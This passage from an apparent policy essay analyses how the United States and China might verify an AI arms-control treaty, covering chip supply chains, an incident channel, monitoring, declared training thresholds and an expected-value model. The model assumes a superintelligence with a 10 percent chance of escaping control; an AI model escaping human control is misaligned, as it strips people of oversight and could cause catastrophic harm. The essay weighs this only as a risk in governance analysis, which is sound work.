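A few companies control the supply of advanced chips, which also gives inspectors an advantage they never had with computer code. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print them. Two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips use. Most AI chips are in a small number of large data centres, so inspectors could cover most of the world's computing power long before finding every cluster. China is building its own supply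 chain, but for now it would be very hard to build a rival one in secret.

Fear of losing control could also change what winning is worth. In the earlier example, an unhindered bid was worth 40, with an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 20. Suppose that a superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of escaping control and that this would cost the state 1,000. The bid is now worth

*0.5 × (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000) − 0.5 × 20 = −15*

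and the government does better to hold back without any threat of sabotage. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent, according to Scher and colleagues. If leaders came to believe them, a treaty would ask each state to give up something it no longer wanted.

### From incident notices to a treaty

Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their agreement in stages, beginning with declarations and exchanges of information. The five conditions imply a somewhat different order, in which governments would start with the promises that require the least sacrifice and make the most demanding one only after testing how to verify it.

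The easiest step is the incident notification channel that the United States and China have already announced, though they still have to settle its reporting rules. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that the rules should distinguish research accidents from deliberate attacks, and that any incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Paul Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

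**Non-interference with monitoring.** Each government would then promise not to disable the satellites and sensors that the other uses to watch its data centres, and not to hide large ones. Both would have to believe that they gain more from watching the other's data centres than from hiding their own. This is a real obstacle. Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can endanger the states that accept it. Because a list of data centres could also be used to choose targets, the two sides might add a promise not to attack the listed sites while inspections continue. A wider ban on sabotage should wait until something else limits bids.

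**Declared thresholds.** Next, each government would announce a size of training run, or a degree of automation in AI research, that it would not allow without telling the other. The promise would not be binding, much like the 1963 resolution on weapons in orbit. It would work only if governments could control their own companies and the threshold were high enough to restrict little at first but low enough to be reached before the danger. To make the declaration credible, each side would also need to show that it had stopped or reported a run that crossed the threshold.

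Governments could make the limits binding by treaty once inspectors had tested their methods in the United States and China and found that they could detect a serious breach in time to respond. Other countries able to build advanced AI would have to join or be unable to get enough chips. American and Chinese leaders would also have to believe that winning the race was unlikely or not worth the risk. A frightening accident might convince them of this, but the treaty's wording could not.

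If each of the three later steps took three years, the treaty would arrive nine years after the incident channel. If efficiency tripled each year, developers would by then need nearly 20,000 times less computing power than at the start. The governments would therefore have to test inspections while still arguing about thresholds, and set the numbers last.
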